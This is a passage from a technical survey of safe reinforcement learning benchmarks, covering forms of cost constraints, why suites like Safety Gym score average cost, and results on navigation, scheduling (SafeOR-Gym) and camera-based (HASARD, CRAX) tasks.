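In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $d$ is a limit on cost, $\delta$ is a limit on probability, and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is a set of states the agent should avoid. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. The survey discounts future costs in the forms that sum costs over time, but the formulas here omit discounting to match how Safety Gym scores agents.

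| Form | Condition | Example for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]\le d$ | Damage to shelving averages at most £25 a shift |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\big]\le d$ | The robot spends at most 25 seconds a shift in the loading bay, on average |
| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t\big]\le\delta$ | At most one shift in 1,000 includes a collision with a person |
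| Expected limit per step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$ | For each minute of the day, the power draw averaged over many days stays below that minute's limit |
| Almost-sure budget | $\mathbb{P}\big[\sum_t c_t\le d\big]=1$ | The robot never uses more than one battery charge in a shift |
| Almost-sure limit per step | $\mathbb{P}[c_t\le d]=1$ for every $t$ | The robot never drives faster than 1.5 metres per second |
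| Almost-sure limit that varies over time | $\mathbb{P}[c_t\le d_t]=1$ for every $t$ | The robot never exceeds a speed limit that drops when people are nearby |

Some of these forms are special cases of others. Counting visits to unsafe states is the same as summing a cost of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a budget for a whole episode into a limit for each step. The limit at any step is what remains of the budget, so $d_{t+1}=d_t-c_t$, starting from $d_0=d$. An agent that has used 22 of its 25 units may incur at most 3 in the next step. An almost-sure budget is therefore a special case of an almost-sure limit that varies over time. The same substitution turns a limit on expected cumulative cost into a limit on expected cost per step, but that limit is the average budget remaining, which depends on the policy, so a designer couldn't write it down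 in advance.

Sauté shows the agent its remaining budget and aims to keep it within that budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. Once the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) justify this strict requirement with the example of aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough. Their theory requires an infinite penalty, but in practice they use a large finite one, so the trained policy only approximates the guarantee.

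The limit that varies over time suits a warehouse floor where people come and go. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study a version in which the agent learns each step's limit only on reaching that step. The agent may reach a state in which no action is safe, so they assume it can always make an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state. That assumption may be reasonable in a warehouse with staff on hand, but much less so for a drone in flight.

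The survey also mentions rules that don't fit the table. One is a cap on the variance of the return, which is useful in finance. Ray and colleagues object that such limits mix up task performance with safety. A cap on the variance of the *cost* would avoid that objection, but it would penalize unusually safe episodes as much as unusually dangerous ones. Another rule, returnability, requires that the agent can always get back to its safe starting state. Temporal logic, a formal language for order and timing, can express rules such as "do not enter the aisle until the light is green". SPOC's household rules, such as turning off a tap within a set number of steps, are close to this kind.

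### Why the suites score an average

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX all report cost as an average over episodes, so by default they test expected cumulative cost. When the cost is 1 in a forbidden zone and 0 outside it, this is also the expected number of visits to unsafe states. None of the four suites scores the other five forms of constraint by default.

The Velocity tasks constrain the average cost per episode, although a speed limit sounds like an almost-sure limit on each step. The suite gives each step above the speed limit a cost of 1 and averages the total over episodes, so a robot that speeds in 20 steps of every episode passes at the usual threshold of 25.

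The average dominates largely because it is convenient. RL algorithms already have the machinery to learn a value function, which is the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Expected total cost has exactly the same form. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, then

$$V_{r-\lambda c}=V_r-\lambda V_c,$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the value functions for reward and cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the constrained problem therefore becomes an ordinary one, which is why Lagrangian methods can use PPO almost unchanged.

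The probability of *any* violation can't be split up this way, because each step's contribution depends on what happened earlier. A second collision in the same episode, for example, adds nothing to the probability. Wachi and colleagues call joint chance constraints "quite challenging" to solve directly and note that most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

The published methods reflect this. In the survey's table of representative work, 22 of the 46 entries are for expected cumulative cost, and no other form has more than eight. According to the survey, the methods in popular open-source libraries are also mostly for expected cumulative cost or an almost-sure budget. Someone who downloads a standard suite and a standard library will probably get a constraint on average cost from both by default.

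### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2%, which with yes/no costs and 1,000-step episodes means that it is unsafe from start to finish. Both policies average 20, so both pass at $d=25$. More testing would not separate them on this measure, because their averages really are equal. Other measures do separate them, but they disagree about which policy is better:

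| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with any violation | 100% | 2% |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2% |
| 95th percentile of cost | 20 | 0 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 400 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0 | 140 |

Which policy is safer depends on what the cost stands for. If each unit is a second spent in a busy loading bay, A is a minor nuisance, while B occasionally blocks the bay for a whole shift. If any violation means the robot has hit somebody, A hits somebody on every shift and B on one shift in fifty. In that case B is much safer, but neither is safe enough to deploy.

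The average cost of the worst episodes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a total cost $C$ and a level $\alpha$, the formula that Sootla and colleagues give is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the minimum for policy B is at $\nu=0$, which gives a CVaR of $20/0.05=400$. Policy A would meet a CVaR limit of 25, but B would not. B would appear perfectly safe under a limit on the 95th percentile, because all of its disasters lie in the 2% of episodes beyond the cut-off. Ray and colleagues mention CVaR limits and chance constraints as possible extensions of the CMDP framework, but Safety Gym's standard score includes neither.

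Policy B's score would also be unstable. In ten test episodes, B would have about an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) of never failing and so scoring a cost of zero. With even one failure, its average cost would be at least 100. With the 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 7.5%. But four or more failures would push the average above the limit of 25, and this would happen in about a quarter of evaluations, even though B's true average is within the limit.

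Trained agents' episode costs also have heavy tails. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) compared five variants of one method on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives to targets. Three variants limit the average cost, and the other two limit the *excess*, the part of each episode's cost above 25. They trained each variant five times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes.

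| Variant | Limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP-NR-Mean | Average | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| UCP-NA | Average | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| UCP-Mean | Average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP | Excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP-NR | Excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All five pass the usual test. Policies that pass are usually ranked by return, so the variant that ranks first exceeds 25 in almost a third of its episodes, while the one that hardly ever exceeds it ranks last. Their returns differ by about 18%, which many operators would gladly give up.

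The limit on excess is equivalent to an almost-sure budget. It requires $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,C-25)]\le 0$, and since the excess is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, partly because there may be no policy that meets the exact condition with a margin. Because of this tolerance and the agent's imperfect estimates of its future costs, some episodes still exceed the budget.

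They also point out that the best solution to an ordinary CMDP can mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. Policy B is an extreme case, and a method that produced it might be solving the stated problem correctly.

### From an average to the chance of any violation

When the hazard is a collision with a person, the warehouse operator probably cares most about the chance that a shift includes any collision at all. An average cost does put an upper bound on that chance. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. With yes/no costs, $N$ is also the total cost, and

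$$\mathbb{P}(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{P}(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe})\;=\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;=\;J_c(\pi).$$

The inequality is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. At $d=25$, the bound is 25, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of any violation with this bound, the designer needs $d=0.05$, which is 500 times stricter. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy that averages exactly 25 violations per episode may violate the rule in every episode or in as few as 2.5% of them.

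The bound can also be far too cautious. Suppose a robot hits something in one shift out of 100 and then stays in contact for 100 steps. Its average cost per shift is 1, which is 20 times a limit of 0.05, although its chance of a violation is only 1%.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable limit on cumulative cost implies a limit on the probability of any violation, but that the two are not equivalent. The result also shows that discounting can remove this guarantee. With a target of 5%, episodes of 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the upper bound on the probability rises from 0.05 to about 115, because an unsafe final step has a weight of only $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. An agent could therefore break the rule at the end of every episode and still meet the discounted limit.

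Training directly on the probability is possible but awkward. Mestres and colleagues tried a constraint that depends only on whether the whole episode was safe, but it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They switched to a cumulative cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. They used this cost to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, then ran the policies on real hardware.

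They measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation. On the squatting task, their method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method, but only with the right penalty weight. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet all the assumptions behind their theoretical guarantees, so the measured violation rates are better evidence than the theorems. They built their own tasks in general robot-learning simulators, so these rates can't be compared with published results on Safety-Gymnasium.

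### One budget for every hazard

A CMDP can have a separate limit for each cost, but Safety Gym's standard tasks apply one threshold to the total, so minor and serious violations count equally. With a budget of 25, an agent can spend 25 steps in a painted zone or 25 steps shoving vases around, and the total cost is the same.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires split the cost of one Safety-Gymnasium task into its parts, which in the harder version of the car task are time in zones, contact with vases and movement of vases. They then trained an agent with a separate budget for each part and varied the budgets at test time. In each setting they report, the total cost is slightly less than the sum of the parts, as expected if a step that both touches and moves a vase counts once.

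With all three budgets at zero, the agent earned a return of −0.33. A budget of 25 for zones alone raised this to 2.36, and the same budget for moving vases alone raised it to 6.58. These figures are quite uncertain (about ±1.3 for zones and ±2.1 for vases), but permission to push vases seems to raise the agent's return more than permission to cross zones. An agent with a single budget for both therefore has a strong incentive to use it on the vases, even if the designer cares much more about the vases than the zones.

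Separate budgets did not hurt performance. With 15 units for each part, the agent earned 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 under a single budget.

A designer could keep one total and give serious violations a larger weight, but the policy could still trade them against minor ones. If each step of contact with a person adds 100 to the total and the limit is an average of 25 per episode, the policy may still average one such step every four episodes, provided it commits no other violations. Preventing that trade requires a separate limit on contact with people.

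Few of the suites score several limits at once, though some of PowerZooJax's tasks keep their costs separate. Researchers could score several limits at once on more of the existing tasks, because Safety Gym already reports each type of cost separately when it occurs.

The warehouse operator would also want different forms of limit for different hazards. A limit on the average is enough for scuffed boxes, but collisions with people call for a chance constraint, and speed calls for a limit that tightens when somebody is close. None of the four larger suites scores such a combination by default.

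### Setting the threshold to zero

If costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that the cost is zero at every step of practically every episode. All seven forms in the table are therefore equivalent when the limit is zero and "unsafe" means "has a positive cost". A researcher can then aim for strict safety with the usual average-cost methods by setting $d=0$.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million training steps and five runs per task. They measured the share of episodes with no violation and the "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table shows their method, SB-TRPO, and six of the ten baselines on two tasks. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to targets among zones and vases, and in Car Circle, a car follows a circle between two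 boundaries. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies.

| Method | Point Goal: clean episodes | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: average cost | Car Circle: clean episodes | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 | 99% | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
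| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 8.7 | 97% | 0.54 | 3.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 17 | 81% | 11 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 42 | 86% | 7.5 | 22 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 88 | 96% | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 | 110 | 75% | 7.1 | 48 |

On Point Goal, SB-TRPO, CPO, C-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian would all pass at the usual average-cost threshold of 25, although between 12% and 32% of their episodes include a violation. A lower average cost can also accompany a higher share of episodes with violations. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 17 on Point Goal, with violations in 21% of episodes. On a speed-limit task with a swimming robot, it averaged 6.3, with violations in 67% of episodes.

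No method came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks, and the safest methods accomplished little of the task. CPO's negative reward on Point Goal means the robot tended to move away from its targets. A robot that never moved would almost certainly do better on both return and safety, with a return of about zero and no violations.

Both main families of method struggle when the cost limit is zero because of how they update. In a Lagrangian method, $\lambda$ falls only when the average cost is below the limit. The average cost can't be below zero, so $\lambda$ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. When CPO finds no nearby policy that meets the limit, it takes the step that reduces cost the most, regardless of reward. Wagner and colleagues found that the updates of CPO and C-TRPO mostly pointed at right angles to the direction of higher reward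 or away from it.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available nearby, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. In a small, finite problem with exact updates, this provably leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost. On Safety-Gymnasium, it balanced reward and cost better than most baselines, but a robot still broke a rule in a third of its episodes, far from the goal of zero violations.

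Wagner and colleagues also tested a limit of 15. On the swimming task, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%, presumably because the robot learned to use its allowance almost every time. On Car Circle it fell from 99% to 54%. They conclude that on easier tasks like these, the looser limit made the baselines less safe without a substantial gain in reward, but their Car Circle results don't fully support this. CPO's safe reward there rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, even though this measure counts no reward from episodes with a violation. The allowance seems to have helped those two methods learn the task.

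Their broader argument is that a positive threshold mixes up the definition of the problem with a setting that makes training work. Learning needs a violation level of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the speed-limit and circle tasks, so a uniform limit of 25 is much looser on some tasks than on others. They accept positive limits for quantities such as battery use and wear. For collisions, their argument is persuasive as a statement of the goal, but no method reaches zero on the harder tasks, so someone still has to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

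An earlier test with a limit of zero, in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), used a very different approach on Safety Gym's Push tasks. The agent picks a nearby target point instead of controlling the robot directly, a planner looks for a path there that avoids the obstacles, and a third component follows the path. On the harder Push task with the simplest robot, the method succeeded in 57% of episodes with an average cost of 0.00. CPO succeeded in 40% at a cost of 27.40, and PPO-Lagrangian in 3% at a cost of 4.81.

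The comparison isn't quite even, because the planner receives noisy obstacle positions, knows which objects are harmful and assumes that nothing harmful moves. It also takes about 0.08 seconds per action, while the baselines take less than 0.001 seconds. Although the limit was zero, Yang and colleagues marked a result as unsafe only if its average cost exceeded 10, so a method could exceed the limit on average without being marked unsafe.

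### The case for keeping the average

The theory of constraints on average cost is well developed. An ordinary CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, whereas limits on the tail of the cost generally require the agent to track the cost it has already accumulated. Tractability is a less decisive argument for constraining the average, since Wachi and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper and 2024 survey that per-step limits are easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice. However, the strongest guarantees for per-step limits depend on assumptions like the emergency stop.

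Comparability is probably the better argument for using the average. Papers since 2019 have reported average return and average cost on much the same tasks, so a new method can be compared with earlier ones. Even researchers who reject the average rely on these comparisons. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train their agent against excess cost but compare it with earlier methods on average cost, where it matches or beats them on all 22 tasks they tried. That result also suggests that the average has some use as a test of methods with stricter aims, since an agent that controls the tail of its cost distribution can do well on it.

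The threshold is also adjustable, so a designer who needs $d=0.05$ can set it. Some newer agents take the limit as an input, which makes it easy to change. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested one trained policy at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, and the operator of such an agent could compare how much return increases with each extra unit of cost before choosing a budget. Sauté agents can adapt to new budgets in a similar way.

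Finally, Ray and colleagues argue that well-designed cost functions can capture a vast range of constraints, and a limit on average cost can indeed express a joint chance constraint. If the state includes a flag that records whether the episode has already had a violation, and only the first violation has a cost of 1, then an episode's total cost is 1 if it had any violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost per episode is therefore the probability of a violation. CPO or PPO-Lagrangian could run on such a task unchanged, with $d=0.05$ for a 5% limit.

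The signal would be sparse, and Mestres and colleagues' experience suggests that learning might stall. Every joint chance constraint also ignores violations after the first in an episode, so once the robot has hit somebody, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid further collisions. A suite that scored the probability of a violation would also need to keep the ordinary cost, with its own limit.

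## Which task families and domains are represented

A warehouse operator may want to automate more than driving, such as deciding which robots charge and when. Each charging decision is a choice between on and off, and it ties up a charger for the next hour. A method that keeps a wheeled robot out of every danger zone may still be useless for scheduling charging, so it matters which tasks the agent was tested on.

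### How to classify a task

Five properties separate the tasks in these suites fairly well:

- The job is what the agent earns reward for, such as reaching a target, running, or meeting demand for electricity. Tasks with similar jobs form a task family.
- Actions can be continuous (how hard to turn the wheels), discrete (which button to press) or mixed (whether to start a generator, and how much power to draw from it).
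- The observation is either a state vector, which lists measurements such as positions and lidar readings, or a camera image.
- One agent may act alone, or several may act at once.
- The horizon is how far ahead the agent has to plan, which is not the same as the length of an episode.

The table classifies the eight suites on the roster that appeared before 2026, plus CRAX. The horizon column is a judgement.

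| Suite | Jobs | Actions | Observation | Agents | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Grid puzzles | Discrete | Grid | One | Short |
| Safety Gym | Navigation, including buttons and pushing | Continuous | State vector | One | Short |
| Safe-Control-Gym | Balancing, following a path | Continuous | State vector | One | Short |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Navigation, running | Continuous | State vector | One | Short |
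| Safety-Gymnasium | Navigation, running, throwing and catching | Continuous | State vector or camera | One or several | Short |
| GUARD | Navigation, chasing, guarding an area | Continuous | State vector | One | Short |
| HASARD | Collecting, shooting, climbing down | Discrete or mixed | Camera | One | Mostly short |
| SafeOR-Gym | Planning, scheduling | Mixed | State vector | One | Up to the whole episode |
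| CRAX | Navigation, walking and running, reaching | Continuous | State vector or camera | One | Short |

Six of the nine suites mainly involve continuous control of a robot over a short horizon. Three more suites add housework (OopsieVerse), running an electricity grid (PowerZooJax) and playing the piano (OmniPiano). None of the twelve includes medical tasks or road traffic, although Ji and colleagues name healthcare and autonomous vehicles as applications where safe RL is particularly relevant.

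### Navigation and running

Navigation and speed-limited running dominate the widely used suites. All 18 of Safety Gym's constrained tasks are navigation tasks, if navigation includes pressing buttons and pushing boxes. Ji and colleagues evaluated 16 algorithms on 54 Safety-Gymnasium environments. Forty are navigation tasks, six have a single agent running under a speed limit, and eight have several agents doing so. The 54 do not include the suite's robotic-hand and camera tasks.

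The 54 environments cover only five kinds of task. The 40 navigation environments combine five robots, two difficulty levels and four tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle), and the rest are running tasks. Good results on all 54 show that a method can handle different robot bodies and layouts, but not that it can handle a wide range of tasks.

CRAX is slightly broader. It has three navigation tasks, four walking or running tasks (only one has a speed limit) and one task in which a robot arm reaches for a target.

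### Tasks that need a detour

In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a good policy reaches the target within 100 to 200 steps on average, and moving closer to the target usually earns reward straight away. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a four-legged robot in a maze where it had to walk around a wall to reach its target. The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the target, so the robot had to give up some reward to get around the wall. Each step too close to a wall had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 25.

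| Method | Episodes that reached the target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% | 41.2 |
| ITES | 88% | 15.2 |

CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer (which plans with a learned model of its surroundings) all count as safe on the maze task, but none of them ever reached the target. Gorbov and colleagues found that their low safety costs came mainly from robots that stayed still. Their own method, ITES, sets a series of nearby targets on the way to the final one. Since they also built the maze, ITES's lead over the other methods may not carry over to other tasks. But the other methods' zero success rates show that a method can pass the safety test on a long-horizon task without learning any of the task.

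Episodes in this maze last 500 steps, half as long as Safety Gym's. Gorbov and colleagues call the task long-horizon because the robot has many joints to control, but the detour seems to matter more, and their explanation of the failures supports this.

### Scheduling and planning in SafeOR-Gym

SafeOR-Gym is the best available test of what the robotics suites leave out. Its nine environments come from operations research, the mathematics of running operations such as factories, supply chains and power systems. They differ from robot navigation in ways that matter for safety.

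Many of the decisions are on/off. In the unit commitment task, the agent decides every hour for a day which of five generators to run and how much power each should produce. The constraints require a generator that has started to stay on for a minimum period and limit how fast its output can change, so a decision at 6 a.m. restricts what the agent may do at noon.

The third difference is that the true optimum is known. The test problems are mostly deterministic, so Ramanujam and colleagues could use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to compute the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. The robotics suites don't provide a comparable optimum. Safety Gym compares returns to those of unconstrained PPO, so a safe method that reaches 40% of PPO's return could be close to the best safe policy or far from it.

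Five of the eight algorithms tested (CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, P3O and FOCOPS) learn only from fresh experience. The other three, Lagrangian versions of DDPG and SAC and a PID-controlled version of SAC, also reuse experience from earlier in training. An algorithm solves an environment "to reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35% of the optimum and its total violation is below 25. The table gives the best result that met the violation limit in each environment.

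| Environment | What the agent decides | Best method within the limit | Shortfall from optimum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduling | When to service compressors, how much to produce | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4% | 19.85 |
| Unit commitment | Which generators to run, and at what power | TRPO-Lagrangian | 11% | 9.19 |
| Grid expansion | Where to build generators and power lines | CRPO | 11% | 0 |
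| Grid storage | When to charge and discharge batteries | SAC-Lagrangian | 27% | 0.03 |
| Inventory | How much stock to order | CRPO | 33% | 0 |
| Blending | How to mix materials of different quality | None | – | 180 or more |
| Resource task network | Which factory tasks to run, in what quantity | None | – | 71 or more |
| State task network | The same, with a choice of machines | None | – | 71 or more |
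| Air separation | Hourly production of liquid gases | None | – | 11,748 or more |

At least one algorithm met the criterion in five of the nine environments. The main comparison covers seven of the environments, including two versions of maintenance scheduling, for a total of eight settings. By a count of the individual results, TRPO-Lagrangian met the criterion in three settings, CPO and CRPO in two each, FOCOPS and SAC-Lagrangian in one each, and the other three algorithms in none. CPO narrowly missed the criterion in a third setting because its reward on the inventory task was 35.2% below the optimum.

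### Why the scheduling tasks defeat the algorithms

Ramanujam and colleagues think this happens because a small change in an action can abruptly change whether it is feasible. RL methods improve a policy by small adjustments, which works best when small adjustments have small effects. In the task networks, a factory task has a minimum batch size. If the minimum is 10 tonnes, the task runs when the stock allows a batch of 10.1, but the environment cancels the batch when the stock allows only 9.9. On/off decisions have the same problem. In the maintenance task, the agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 and the environment rounds it, so moving from 0.49 to 0.51 takes a compressor out of service for days.

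They also blame delayed feedback. Starting a batch occupies a machine and uses up materials that later tasks need, so a violation may appear many steps after the decision that caused it.

The blending task adds another difficulty because its constraints are nonconvex. An agent may be unable to move gradually from one acceptable plan to another without breaking a rule on the way. Most of the algorithms earned almost nothing, compared with an optimum of 1,800. SAC-Lagrangian earned 524, but incurred a constraint cost of more than 33,000. CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to keep stocks within their limits, but they increasingly violated the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. An algorithm trained only on the total cost doesn't treat the two rules separately.

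This explanation is plausible, but some of the failures may have other causes. Four algorithms finished with a cost of exactly 71 in the resource task network, as did three in the state task network. These identical costs may come from the environment. When an agent proposes an impossible batch, the environment corrects it and adds the size of the correction to the cost. In the paper's formula for the resource task network, the lowest action an agent can choose corresponds to the minimum batch size, not to zero. If that minimum is above zero, an agent can't ask for a task to stay idle, and it incurs a cost whenever the task can't run. In that case, a cost of 25 may be impossible under any policy. Confirming this would require checking the code and the parameters.

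Training time is another possible factor. Runs on the two task networks took 7 to 22 minutes, while runs on unit commitment took about 4 to 9 hours. Some of that difference reflects simulation speed, but it would be worth training for longer before concluding that the methods can't solve the problem.

In the first version of their paper, Ramanujam and colleagues tested only five algorithms, and none solved the grid storage task. They added three more for the 2026 journal version, and one of those, SAC-Lagrangian, solved it. When every tested algorithm fails a task, the result may therefore reflect the choice of algorithms as much as the task itself.

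### What counts as unsafe in a power system

In several SafeOR-Gym tasks, inaction can cause harm, which is rarely the case in the robotics suites. In the grid expansion task, failing to meet electricity demand adds to the cost. DDPG-Lagrangian earned a reward of −19 there, far above the constrained optimum of −267.7, presumably because it built almost nothing. Its cost was 689,140. A reward above the constrained optimum shows that a policy has violated the constraints, but researchers can only use this check when they know the optimum.

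Unit commitment, unlike the other task, does not treat a blackout as unsafe. Unmet demand lowers the reward but adds nothing to the safety cost. P3O had a perfect safety score on unit commitment, although its operating costs, which include penalties for unmet demand, were 2.8 times the optimum. An operator who cares about blackouts would have to include unmet demand in the safety cost before using the unit commitment results.

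The inventory task is a weak test of safety in its current form. All eight algorithms finished with a constraint cost of zero, including SAC-Lagrangian, which lost 14,387 when the optimum was a profit of 11,266. All eight are constrained methods, so the comparison also lacks an unconstrained baseline.

The same task shows how lenient the 35% criterion is. Ramanujam and colleagues tried a classic reorder rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It came within 2.8% of the optimum and earned 44% more than the best learned policy. A simple non-learning method is therefore worth including in any comparison, at least in fields that already have good ones. Gurobi can solve this problem exactly. Having a known answer helps with diagnosis, which is the suite's purpose, but the operational case for RL is stronger when demand is uncertain. Ramanujam and colleagues list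 uncertainty and multiple agents among the extensions they would like to see.

### Learning from camera images

Most of the results so far come from agents that receive exact measurements. A real robot often has to work from a camera, and Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built a suite in which it always does. The agent sees the world of the video game *Doom* in first person, as an image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. There are six tasks:

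- In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons back to its starting point and incurs a cost for exceeding its carrying capacity.
- In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and has to avoid similar items that are poisonous.
- In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies and must not hit neutral bystanders.
- In Volcanic Venture, it jumps between platforms over lava.
- In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave, and long falls injure it.
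- In Detonator's Dilemma, it blows up barrels without hurting bystanders or itself.

These costs are more varied than those of the navigation suites. In Collateral Damage, for example, the agent has to predict where a bystander will be when the rocket lands. Many of the costs also grow with the severity of the harm.

Each task has three levels. The experiments covered six baselines, each with five seeds and 500 million training steps. The table shows Remedy Rush, where the cost limit is about 5.

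| Method | Level 1: reward | Level 1: cost | Level 3: reward | Level 3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 50.78 | 52.44 | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 28.21 | 6.75 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.37 | 5.25 | 8.02 | 9.74 |
| PPO-Sauté | 20.50 | 9.18 | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| PPO-PID | 38.19 | 4.90 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| P3O | 37.90 | 4.78 | 14.29 | 4.19 |

PPO earns about the same reward at Levels 1 and 3, so Level 3 is not much harder for an agent that ignores poison. PPO-PID earns 75% of PPO's reward at Level 1 but only 25% at Level 3. Most of the added difficulty is therefore in earning reward safely, which is what a safety benchmark should measure. The fixed penalty also fails as Ray and colleagues warned in 2019. A penalty weight that gives a moderate compromise at Level 1 produces an agent that collects nothing at Level 3.

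Tomilin and colleagues judge PPO-PID the most effective method across the six HASARD tasks. They also found that some of the lost reward is due to how the agents train. PPO-PID earned a reward of 6.65 on Level 3 of Remedy Rush when it trained only on that level for 300 million steps. When it divided the same number of steps equally between Levels 1, 2 and 3, it earned 18.82 on Level 3 and stayed within the limit.

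Perception is also part of the difficulty. When the researchers coloured each kind of object uniformly, PPO-PID's reward on Armament Burden rose by 21% at a similar cost. When they added depth information on Precipice Plunge, unconstrained PPO's reward rose by 34%. Poor results on a camera task may therefore come from problems with perception rather than with constraints.

In CRAX's image experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from either a camera on the robot or an external one. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, not even unconstrained PPO.

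On the remaining three tasks, in which a simple robot drives to targets, pushes a block or follows a circle, every method earned less reward with the on-board camera than with the state vector, and the least with the outside camera. No method learned the block-pushing task from the outside camera. The constrained methods also stayed within the cost limit less reliably when they used camera input.

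Tomilin and colleagues conclude that safe learning from pixels is an open challenge in CRAX. On the five failed tasks, though, the agents didn't behave competently, so the results don't measure safety. Those tasks can't yet distinguish good constrained methods from bad ones when the input is an image. HASARD avoids this problem by design because standard RL algorithms can earn high rewards on its tasks. But its agents press buttons in a game rather than control a body joint by joint, so a good HASARD result is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a legged robot with a camera.

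Safety-Gymnasium also has camera tasks. The HASARD paper criticises them because the robots never move vertically, which reduces every task to navigation in two dimensions. That criticism hardly matters for a warehouse robot on a flat floor.

### Several agents and robotic hands

Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent running tasks divide one robot's body between several agents. In one version of the ant task, two agents control four joints each. The agents share a single reward, but the formal model allows each agent its own costs and limits. In Ji and colleagues' results for seven of these tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on all seven, while MACPO exceeded it on four.

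These tasks test whether agents can stay safe when each controls only part of a body. Because the agents share that body and a reward, the tasks don't cover conflicts between separate machines with different goals. For example, two delivery robots that need to use the same aisle may each behave safely alone but block a fire exit together.

The robotic hand tasks in the same suite add fine control of many joints, but their costs depend only on finger angles, so they do not test whether a hand squeezes too hard. OmniPiano, which limits contact force, and OopsieVerse, which measures physical damage, come closer to testing this. Both are better than Safety Gym's vases for supporting claims about handling fragile goods.

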